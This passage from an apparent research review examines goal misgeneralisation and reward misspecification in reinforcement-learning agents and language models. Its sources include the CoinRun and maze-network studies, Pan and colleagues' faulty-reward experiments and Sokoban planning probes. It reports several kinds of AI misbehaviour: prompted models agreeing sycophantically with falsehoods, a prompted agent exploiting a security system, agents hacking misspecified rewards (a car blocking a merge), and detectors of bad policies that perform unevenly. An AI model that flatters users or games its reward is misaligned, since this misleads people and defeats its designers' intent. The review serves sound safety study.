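Xu and colleagues tested these predictions, without any training, on models from six families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. At each of 50 steps, the prompt listed the model's ten most recent choices and their rewards, and asked it to choose again. They justify this method by citing theoretical work according to which a language model that learns from examples in its prompt performs something like Bayesian inference.

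In the sycophancy test, a user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model could either agree with it or correct it. The prompt told the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at its history to see what earned reward. The test covered a grid of 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, with ten random seeds for each.

The results broadly matched the table. The models were almost always honest when only honesty earned high reward, and almost always sycophantic when only agreement did. When both earned high reward, the results varied a lot between runs. The models switched most often when both earned low reward.

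A much simpler rule, repeating an action after a reward and changing it after a failure, also predicts some of this pattern. A model following this rule would switch on 80% of steps if both actions were rewarded 20% of the time, but on 20% of steps if both were rewarded 80% of the time. The rule requires no belief about how the two rewards are related. With a memory of only ten steps, even a model with accurate assumptions would sometimes misjudge which action was better. Researchers could test for the belief by making agreement fail repeatedly and asking the model after each failure how likely honesty is to succeed. If the model has the belief that Xu and colleagues describe, its estimate should rise each time.

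The deception test is weaker evidence because the prompts determine much of the result. The overconfident agent's prompt described it as a hacker that believes its risk of being caught is below 10% and rarely updates this belief "even after failures". The agent chose to exploit a security system nearly 100% of the time, even as the true risk approached certainty. The pessimistic agent's prompt put the risk above 90%, and this agent almost never exploited the system, even when there was no risk. A model that simply followed its instructions would produce both results. The pessimistic prompt also described safety as the agent's highest priority, so it changed the agent's apparent goal along with its belief.

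Under the third prompt, the agent had to estimate the risk from its experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. It exploited the system less as the true risk rose, but often still exploited it somewhat when the risk was above 45%. An agent with enough experience that followed the prompt exactly would have stopped above that level, so this agent's errors may be partly due to its short memory or imperfect reasoning.

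These results show that language models respond to rewards and stated beliefs in their prompts, but they don't show why training makes models sycophantic. Training with PPO needn't produce the trap. For example, if a policy agrees with users 90% of the time, and raters approve of 60% of sycophantic answers and 90% of honest ones, its average approval is 63%. An honest answer then has an advantage of 0.27 and a sycophantic one an advantage of −0.03, so PPO would make honesty more likely, whereas an agent with Xu and colleagues' beliefs would keep agreeing. PPO adjusts the probability of each action directly from the rewards that followed it, without first summarizing those rewards in a single θ.

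The trap could still arise in a trained model if its network represented agreement and accuracy as opposites, so that learning to give one kind of answer suppressed the other. Xu and colleagues assume a relationship like this but don't look for it inside a network. Most of the economic literature also takes the wrong model as given, as *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) points out. The theory can predict what an agent with a particular wrong model will do, but not which wrong model, if any, training has produced.

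### Planning with a faulty simulator

The theory fits PPO less well than it fits agents that use a learned model to choose actions. Ha and Schmidhuber described an influential design of this kind in *World Models* (2018). Zhao explains in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that their method trains the model of the environment separately, during a stage of exploration that ignores rewards. Such a model can be accurate where the agent explored but wrong about the places that matter later.

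Errors in a learned simulator are especially harmful because an agent that plans with it tends to choose actions that look good only because of those errors. Suppose the agent is in cell 3 of the corridor and the coin is in cell 10. The agent's simulator is correct except that it predicts that a step left from cell 1 leads to cell 10. Reaching the coin actually takes seven moves to the right, but in the simulator it takes only three moves to the left. The agent chooses the shorter route and walks into the wall.

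Even rare errors in a model can often mislead an agent that searches over many plans. For example, a simulator might have an independent 3% chance of greatly overrating each of 100 plans that are equally good in reality. An agent that picks a plan at random has a 3% chance of picking an overrated one. If it instead picks the plan that the simulator rates highest, that chance rises to about 95%, because it will pick an overrated plan whenever there is at least one.

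Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied agents that plan by imagining situations to aim for, called targets. They built a grid world in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava and then defeat a monster. Some imagined targets can't exist, such as a grid without the agent in it. Others are possible situations that the agent can no longer reach. For example, the agent can't put the sword down, so once it has the sword, it can't reach any situation in which it lacks one.

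About 3% of the targets that the agents imagined were impossible, and about 5% were real but out of reach. LEAP, an agent that plans a whole chain of targets, is particularly vulnerable because one bad target spoils the chain. If 8% of targets are bad and errors are independent, a chain of five has a 34% chance of containing at least one bad target. LEAP failed so often on 12 by 12 grids that the researchers reported its results on 8 by 8 grids instead.

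To fix this, they added a separate network, the evaluator, that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. After each real step, the evaluator moves its estimate towards one plus its estimate from the new position. The estimate from the new position is 0 if the agent has reached the target and infinite if the episode has ended without reaching it. For a target that the agent can never reach, the estimates keep rising, and the agent learns to reject it.

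To do this, the evaluator needs training data that includes unreachable targets. A common method trains only on targets that the agent reached later in the same episode, so it provides no examples of unreachable ones. Zhao and colleagues added targets that the agent had imagined and targets from other episodes. They argue that more training on badly chosen data wouldn't solve the problem.

The researchers trained an agent called Skipper on 50 grids and tested it on new ones, some with more lava and some with less. With the evaluator, Skipper chose unreachable targets less often and performed better on the new grids. LEAP also improved. Dyna, an older method that uses imagined steps as extra training data, improved too once the evaluator discarded the impossible ones. These experiments are better evidence for the wrong-model explanation than the prompted ones, because the researchers corrected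 the agents' beliefs about what they could reach, left the reward unchanged, and saw the behaviour improve.

Zhao and colleagues also describe goal misgeneralisation as a delusional behaviour, in which an agent competently pursues a problematic target. But their evaluator wouldn't have helped the CoinRun agent, because the end of the level is a real place that the agent can reach.

### Wrong goal or wrong belief

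The CoinRun agent ran past a coin and on to the end of the level. Two explanations predict this behaviour. The agent's goal may have been to reach the end, or its goal may have been to get the coin and its model of the world wrongly placed the coin at the end, perhaps because training had never required it to recognise a coin anywhere else.

This ambiguity is partly mathematical, because an agent that maximises expected utility compares sums of probability times utility. An observer can therefore explain its preference for an action by assuming either a higher probability of success or a higher utility of succeeding. Suppose one agent thinks the coin is equally likely to be here or at the end, and assigns a utility of 2 to a coin at the end and 1 to a coin here. Running on has an expected utility of 1, and stopping has an expected utility of 0.5. A second agent assigns a utility of 1.5 to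 either coin, but thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the coin is at the end. Its expected utilities are also 1 and 0.5.

If both agents update by Bayes' rule, evidence about the coin's location won't help an observer tell them apart. A clue that is twice as likely if the coin is here than if it is at the end halves the odds both agents give to the end, and leaves both indifferent between the two places. Conclusive evidence that the coin is here makes both go to it. An observer therefore has to assume something about an agent's goals to infer its beliefs, or something about its beliefs to infer its goals.

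More extreme hypotheses are easier to tell apart. An agent that cares only about the end of the level will run past the coin however good its evidence is, while one that wants the coin and can learn will eventually stop for it. But an agent with a misspecified model may not learn. If it can't represent a coin anywhere but at the end, it will also ignore the evidence, like the deceptive agent that could never believe in a high risk. An agent that keeps running past the coin therefore doesn't necessarily have the wrong goal.

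Two other interventions could help. Researchers could watch what the agent does when it reaches the end and finds no coin, or they could replace its model of the world with an accurate one and leave its goal alone. The expected results for three possible agents are as follows:

| Agent | First run | At the end, with no coin there | With an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the end of the level | Passes the coin | Stays | Passes the coin |
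| Wants the coin, expects it at the end, can learn | Passes the coin | Goes back to look for it | Stops for the coin |
| Wants the coin, can't represent it elsewhere | Passes the coin | Searches near the end | Stops for the coin |

Researchers can replace a planning agent's model of the world if the agent stores it separately from its estimate of reward. The CoinRun agent has no such separate model, and it has no memory, so it can't learn during an episode that the coin isn't where it expected. Retraining it with the coin in different places would probably fix its behaviour, but wouldn't show whether its goal or its beliefs had been wrong, because the same updates could change either or both.

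## Can behaviour and internal evidence show that a policy has a goal?

If we explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour by a wrong goal or a wrong belief, we assume that it has goals and beliefs. It might have only a large set of rules for responding to what is on the screen. Researchers have looked for evidence of a goal by comparing explanations of an agent's behaviour, examining its network, and testing whether its choices are consistent with one another.

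### Comparing a goal with a fixed rule

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do: reasoning from its construction and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this distinction into a statistical test. They describe a "device" by how it responds to each input and an "agent" by what it tries to achieve.

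The device description is better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo could play well without search, but "it wants to win at Go" still describes the network far more briefly than a list of its parameters would.

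Langosco and colleagues used this test to define goal misgeneralisation. Let τ be a trajectory. The two explanations give it the probabilities

p_agt(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) η_agt(R),

p_dev(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) η_dev(d).

Here R is a reward function that an agent might pursue, d is a fixed policy, and each η is a prior, meaning how plausible each possibility was before anyone saw the behaviour. If agents and devices are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its trajectories there.

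The answer depends on which devices the observer considers. Suppose a system walks from cell 5 of the ten-cell corridor to cell 10. Assume that the ten cells are equally likely goals, and that an agent walks straight to its goal and stops. Only cell 10 fits, so p_agt is 1/10. If the only devices are "always go right", "always go left" and "always stay put", one in three fits, and the probability that the system is an agent is 23%. But if a device can be any table that lists one of these three moves for each cell, only one table in 3⁵, or 243, has the right entries for cells 5 to 9, and the probability rises to 96%.

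Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is relative to an observer. They also consider allowing every possible computer program as a device, with shorter programs treated as more plausible. This doesn't remove the problem, because some of those programs are planners with a goal written into them, so the device explanation can never be much worse than the agent explanation. If the prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run, everything may look like an agent, because the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time its planning takes.

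### What the gridworld test established

Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The possible goals were all the accessible cells, plus the actual position of the target, which could vary. A device could see only what kind of cell lay ahead of it in the direction of its last move. Both explanations allowed for errors at an unknown rate. In the results, a lower value of −log p means that an explanation fits better:

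| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: takes the shortest path to the target's usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation: still goes to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: moves at random unless it meets the route it memorised | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: takes the shortest path to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

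The test gave the expected answer for all four behaviours, but the researchers had scripted them, so it did not classify a trained network. The capability failure was also an easy case. Its random moves fit both explanations badly, and the device explanation fit only slightly better. A harder case would be a policy that navigates skilfully by local rules, as some trained agents do according to the shortcut explanation.

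The test would be much harder to apply to CoinRun. The observer would have to list the plausible goals, say how likely each one is, and know how an agent pursuing it would behave. One way to learn how such agents behave is to train one on each reward function and record what it does, but Langosco and colleagues say this is intractable. They add that some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit naturally into either category. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues had tested their method only in small gridworlds, and proposes a method for more complex environments that uses a policy's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

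### An actor and a critic that disagree

Either the actor, which chooses the CoinRun agent's moves, or the critic, which estimates its return, could be said to indicate the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues gave the trained critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In training, the end wall had predicted reward just as well as the coin beside it.

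The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an actor that sought the states the critic rated highest would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor's choices didn't match the critic's estimates even though the two share most of their network and used the same processed image.

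"Move right" is the better description of the agent's goal after training, because the critic no longer affects the agent's actions. The critic's output is a prediction of return, so its failure to respond to the coin is more like a wrong belief than a second goal. But that belief can't explain the actor's behaviour, because an agent that wanted reward and expected it at the wall would have no reason to leave the wall. The experiment is therefore evidence against describing the CoinRun agent as a planner that wants the coin and is mistaken about where it is.

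The disagreement would matter again if training resumed. Suppose the critic values the wall at 8 and the space beyond it at 5. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, stepping through the wall without a reward has an advantage of 0.999 × 5 − 8, or about −3. PPO would at first make that step less likely, so the agent might learn to stop at the wall even though the reward rule hadn't changed. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its earlier behaviour would then have to infer a different one.

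### Inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. During training, the cheese was placed at random within the 5-by-5 region at the top right of each maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

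The researchers collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. The researchers predicted the outcome from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The network was less likely to go to the cheese when these distances were greater. Together, they predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

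Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. But a single goal could produce much the same pattern, because an agent that valued both places and discounted later rewards would also go to the cheese when it was near. Straight-line distance wouldn't affect that agent's choice if the number of steps stayed the same, and the two measures can differ because walls can put a nearby piece of cheese a long walk away. The researchers found that straight-line distance did affect the network's behaviour when the number of steps stayed the same, and they suggest that seeing the cheese close by triggers its pursuit.

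The evidence for this trigger is not strong. The two distances from the fork usually rise and fall together, and leaving out the straight-line distance reduced the accuracy only to 81.7%. The researchers also ran the analysis on 13 networks with training regions of different sizes. The straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in a fourth.

The internal evidence comes from a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels with high activations at the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

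A further check gave less clear results. The researchers replaced the cheese-tracking channels' activations with activations from other mazes, and measured the average change in the network's action probabilities across all the free squares of 30 mazes. The change was 0.88% when the other mazes had the cheese in the same place and 1.26% when they were chosen at random. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. The cheese-tracking channels therefore respond to the cheese, but they seem to carry other information that affects behaviour as well.

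The researchers could also steer the network by raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Putting real cheese at the chosen spot worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Steering worked less well the further the chosen spot was from the route to the top right corner.

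These edits may have changed what the network detected without changing its goal. Raising an activation in channel 55 is like giving the network false information about where the cheese is. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it didn't make the network seek cheese more.

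Even so, the steering results are hard to reconcile with simple rules that link particular arrangements of walls to particular moves. Changing one number altered a whole route through a maze, including turns in several directions, and such rules would have no such number to change. The network seems to have some ability to find a route to a marked place, but its failures far from the usual route suggest that this ability is tied to the kind of route it took in training.

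### Consistent preferences in new situations

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the behaviour of many agents rather than the internals of one. They used PPO to train agents to reach a coloured shape in randomly generated mazes of 8 by 8 cells. The target was a cross, plus, diamond or ring, coloured red, blue or black. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step.

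The researchers trained twelve agents for 3 million steps, each on one target. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red and black targets, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in all. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects whose colour or shape was never part of a target. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first.

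Training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been inconsistent. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score s for each agent and assuming that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

This formula places strong limits on an agent's choices. If the odds are 3 to 1 that an agent chooses A over B, and 2 to 1 that it chooses B over C, they must be 6 to 1 that it chooses A over C. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in the rest. They were right in 89.73% of cases, excluding near-ties. This is an average over nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

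A stable goal of the usual kind requires such consistency, but an agent can be consistent without having one. A steel ball released between two magnets would roll to the stronger one, and its "choices" among many magnets would fit a ranking. The agents did more than the ball because they had to find a way round walls, but a network that responded more strongly to some colours and shapes than to others could also produce consistent scores without representing any outcome. The agents also typically didn't pursue most of the objects.

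The scores show that earlier training affects later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. When two successive targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. When targets shared a feature, the order of training also affected the final preferences.

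### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences from an agent's training alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object, and the probability that the agent reaches it when it is the only one in the maze, are

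v = φ · Sw and P = e^v / (1 + e^v).

The list φ has a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for every other feature. S is a table of numbers, the same for all agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how learning about one feature affects the others. In each stage, the simulation changes w to increase

J = P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P).

The term h(P) is largest when P is 0.5, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The gradient of J is

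(1 − τv) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ.

It reaches 0 when v = 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, a target's value therefore stops rising at 1.43, where P is 81%. If each stage runs until then, its total effect is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Each stage moves w in a direction set by the current target, just far enough to bring that target's value to 1/τ. Training on a red cross barely changes what an agent has learned about diamonds, so old preferences persist. If the agent already values red, the red cross starts with some value, so the agent learns less about crosses.

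The published values of S allow a worked example. If w starts at 0, the formula gives these values for three features:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so both agents value the red cross at 1.43. But the agent trained in two stages values a red diamond at 1.67, which is more than it values the target it trained on last. Testing this agent only with red crosses wouldn't reveal its older and stronger preference.

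The full method predicted which object an agent preferred with 87.71% accuracy on the data used to fit it. Accuracy was 79.03% when the researchers excluded the outcome of reaching neither object and compared only the relative rates of reaching the two. In the same two comparisons, a version that used only the last stage of training had accuracies of 77.28% and 71.69%. The full method also worked when the researchers fitted it to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict the behaviour of agents trained in two. Its average error, measured by KL divergence, was then 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely.

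A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, with an error of 0.1534 against 0.1513 on all the data. An agent's preferences in these mazes therefore depend heavily on its history, but on average little on the order of the stages. The method doesn't show that the ten numbers exist anywhere in the network, because Brown and Young didn't look for them there. They also used only one kind of network, one kind of maze and one random seed per agent.

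### Why shape won in one experiment and colour in another

Brown and Young found that shape usually affected their agents' choices more than colour did, but in Langosco and colleagues' line-and-gem test, the agent chose colour over shape. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why these results differ.

One is how well the agents could see the shapes. In the line-and-gem test, mazes of up to 25 by 25 cells were shrunk to images of 64 by 64 pixels, so cells in the largest mazes were less than three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. The yellow line and the yellow gem were also slightly different shades. Brown and Young's cells were 16 pixels wide, so their agents could see shapes much more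 reliably.

Visibility can't be the whole explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, clearly visible shapes and pure colours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line, so they appeared to have switched from preferring colour to preferring shape.

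The researchers attribute this mainly to how computers store colour. Images have separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, for the same reward. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can detect the gem but not a red line. On a black background, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship explained 56% of the variation between agents, so something else must also have influenced their choices.

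Saying that these agents want yellow things therefore describes many of them poorly. A rule that they go to whatever is bright in the green channel would predict more of their choices, though this rule is not obvious from looking at the maze. A goal inferred from one network also may not apply to another produced by the same training procedure. In a separate group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

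The other difference is in the features. Shape is stronger than colour only on average across Brown and Young's features. Their agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. In the fitted model, the strength of the cross is 8.9, compared with 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. Whether an agent prefers shape or colour therefore depends on the particular shape and colour. Nobody has measured a line and a gem on this scale.

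The networks and the length of training also differed, and either could affect the outcome. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of network on the same objects at the same resolution, with many random seeds. Until then, the two results don't support a general claim that agents prefer colour or shape.

### What would count for a goal

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal workings can establish whether a policy has a goal, partly because the same evidence fits both a broad goal and a narrower one. The maze network's goal could be "reach the cheese" or "reach the cheese unless it is far from the corner". This is a good objection to claims of having found an agent's one true goal. But the two descriptions predict different behaviour when the cheese is far from the corner, so an experiment can show that one of them is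 wrong.

A goal is a useful explanation when it is shorter than a list of what the agent does in each situation and still predicts what it will do in new ones. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to change its goal during a trajectory, as long as it does so rarely. If an observer has to suppose a new goal at every fork in the maze, the goals amount to a list of what the agent does at each fork. The claim that the maze network has several context-dependent goals therefore depends on how well we can predict when it pursues each one. Predictions based on the three distances corrected about two-fifths of the errors made by always predicting that the network would reach the cheese.

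*Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a stricter behavioural test, in which a system is trying to influence something only if it would act differently if its actions had a different effect on that thing. Researchers could apply this to CoinRun by building levels in which the only way to the right-hand end starts with a long detour to the left. An agent whose goal is to reach the end should take the detour, while one that follows the rule "press right unless there is a hazard" should get stuck.

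If the agent got stuck, it might still have the goal but lack the skill to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language-model agent chose worse actions on grids that were larger or had more obstacles, and, on the larger grids, when the goal was further away. Researchers would therefore need a control, such as an agent of the same design that had practised such detours to reach a different target. If the control took the detour to its own target and then to the end of the level, the detour itself would not be the problem.

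Internal evidence for a goal would be stronger if it separated the goal from the perception of the object. Suppose a maze contains cheese and a gem, and the network represents the position of each. An edit that sent the agent to the gem while leaving both representations unchanged would alter what the agent pursues but not what it detects. If one such edit worked from any starting point and in any layout, it would be good evidence for a goal, but if each layout needed its own edit, the network would be better described as a collection of rules.

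No experiment has yet produced such an edit. The CoinRun policy keeps moving right even past the place to which its critic assigns the highest value, which suggests that it is following a direction more than trying to reach a particular place. The evidence for a goal is stronger in the maze network, which can reach a place marked by a single activation, though not reliably across the maze.

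## Do more capacity and more computation remove the failures?

The maze network might reach marked places more reliably if it had more parameters, more training or more time to compute before each move. That would help if it was heading for the cheese, but if it was heading for the corner, it would reach the wrong place more often. Researchers have studied capacity, training and decision-time computation in different tasks and for different failures, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

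### Larger networks with a faulty reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately trained agents on rewards that differed from the true reward, which represented what the designers wanted.

The researchers used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent controlled the acceleration of a few cars among many simulated human drivers. In an epidemic simulator that used data from Austin, Texas, it tightened or relaxed social distancing. In the other two, it gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes and flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards for these environments. Some gave the right quantities the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others replaced a quantity with a similar one, such as average commuting time with average speed. One measured speed only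 near the point where cars merged.

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. For five of the nine training rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases it fell suddenly at a particular size, when the agents switched to a different strategy. They call this a phase transition.

In one of the sudden cases, the agent drove a car that had to join a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the training reward favoured high average speed. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it merged, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down.

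A small gain in one reward can come with a large loss in the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that 19 cars are on the motorway, one is waiting to join, and each has 1 km to go. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 22 metres per second and save about five seconds each, and the average speed of all 20 rises to 20.9. But if the stopped car is still there after ten minutes, the average journey time has already risen to 73 seconds. A car that merged hesitantly would hold everyone up and do badly by both measures. This may help explain why the change was sudden, because a policy halfway between the two strategies would earn less than either.

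The failures in the other environments are milder. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the true reward also included the political cost of restricting people before many were visibly ill. In the diabetes simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. At the researchers' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 or so units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, though a patient who could afford it might still prefer it.

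More capacity sometimes helped. In one version of Riverraid, agents earned the training reward by surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more. The effect of capacity therefore depended on whether the best ways to earn the training reward also earned the true reward.

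### More training, finer actions and better observations

Pan and colleagues tried three other ways to make agents more capable, each in a single environment. In one, they trained Riverraid agents for longer on a reward that penalised jerky movement too little. The true reward rose at first, then fell. Larger networks trained on the same faulty reward had not lowered the true reward, so extra capacity and extra training can have different effects in the same game.

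In the traffic simulator, the researchers rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed number. When they made that number smaller, so that the agent could act more precisely, the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulator, they tested more of the population, which gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. The training reward stayed about the same in both experiments, so the agents had not become better at earning it. This makes it harder to blame the fall in true reward on more effective pursuit of the wrong reward.

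A designer cannot rule out these failures by checking that the two rewards usually rise and fall together. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes for each agent they checked. In most cases it was clearly positive, even where larger networks later lowered the true reward. The motorway agent was the exception, with a negative correlation. Its training reward was therefore worse than a typical one, so this vivid example may be unrepresentative.

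The researchers also tested detectors meant to catch bad policies without measuring the true reward. Each detector compared a new agent's action probabilities with those of a smaller agent the researchers trusted. A detector's score was the probability that it would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores on the five tasks ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

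### What follows when the reward is correct

The agents in these experiments failed in the environment they had trained in, without any distribution shift, because the training reward favoured the failure. Stopping the car earned more reward than merging, so training pushed any network that could find this strategy towards it.

In CoinRun, by contrast, the training reward was correct and didn't favour the coin over the end of the level, whatever the size of the network. The results of Pan and colleagues therefore don't show whether larger networks are more or less likely to learn proxy goals. A larger network may represent the intended goal more easily, but it may also learn new proxies.

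The results are more relevant to an agent that already has a proxy goal. Once it leaves its training conditions, that agent is much like one with a faulty reward. It may need a certain level of skill to find the most harmful ways of reaching its goal, so tests on a small agent could miss a failure that appears in a larger one. The analogy is limited because the updates in these experiments encouraged the harmful behaviour, whereas updates discourage behaviour driven by a proxy goal when it lowers the agent's reward during training.

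### Thinking before an irreversible move

Decision-time computation is easier to study separately, because researchers can add it after training without changing the network's parameters. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible.

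Their network follows a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has 1.29 million parameters, keeps an internal state from one step to the next, and runs its three layers three times before each action. The researchers trained it on levels with four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. To give it more time, they showed it the same picture repeatedly at the start of a level and didn't carry out the moves it chose, while its internal state kept changing.

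Six of these thinking steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. More than 16 lowered it slightly from its peak. The benefit was greatest in levels with long solutions. In levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without any, it failed because it placed its first box about four steps too early, which earned an easy reward of 1 but blocked the way for another box.

This is a capability failure, and extra computation reduced it. The agent's parameters stayed the same, so it can't have learned anything new about the game during the test. It didn't need a different goal either, since the reward for finishing a level was 10 throughout. It needed a few more passes through the same layers before it acted.

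### How the plan improves

To find out what the network does in this time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained probes on another network of the same design. Probes are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever would, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Together, these predictions form a map of what the agent is going to do.

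When the researchers gave the agent five thinking steps, the network ran its layers 15 more times, and the map matched the agent's later moves better. In some levels, the map at first showed a box taking a direct route that was blocked, then changed to a longer route that worked. The map often grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

A probe might detect a plan that the network doesn't use. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the activations to encourage a different plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long walking route, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent took the short route. Edits to the last layer made it solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of walking cases and 80.6% of pushing cases. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

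Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test, using difficult levels they had not built for the purpose. Their edits to a box's planned direction changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three other directions without immediately jamming the box. Edits seemed to have less effect on the network when they would have led to an obvious dead end.

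The same researchers found that the agent had learned to gain thinking time. It sometimes walked in a loop without touching any boxes. Most of these loops began within the first five steps of a level. At the start of a loop, the agent's plan matched its later moves less well than at the same point in other episodes (51% against 68% on the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy). The plan then improved 60% faster per step than in those episodes.

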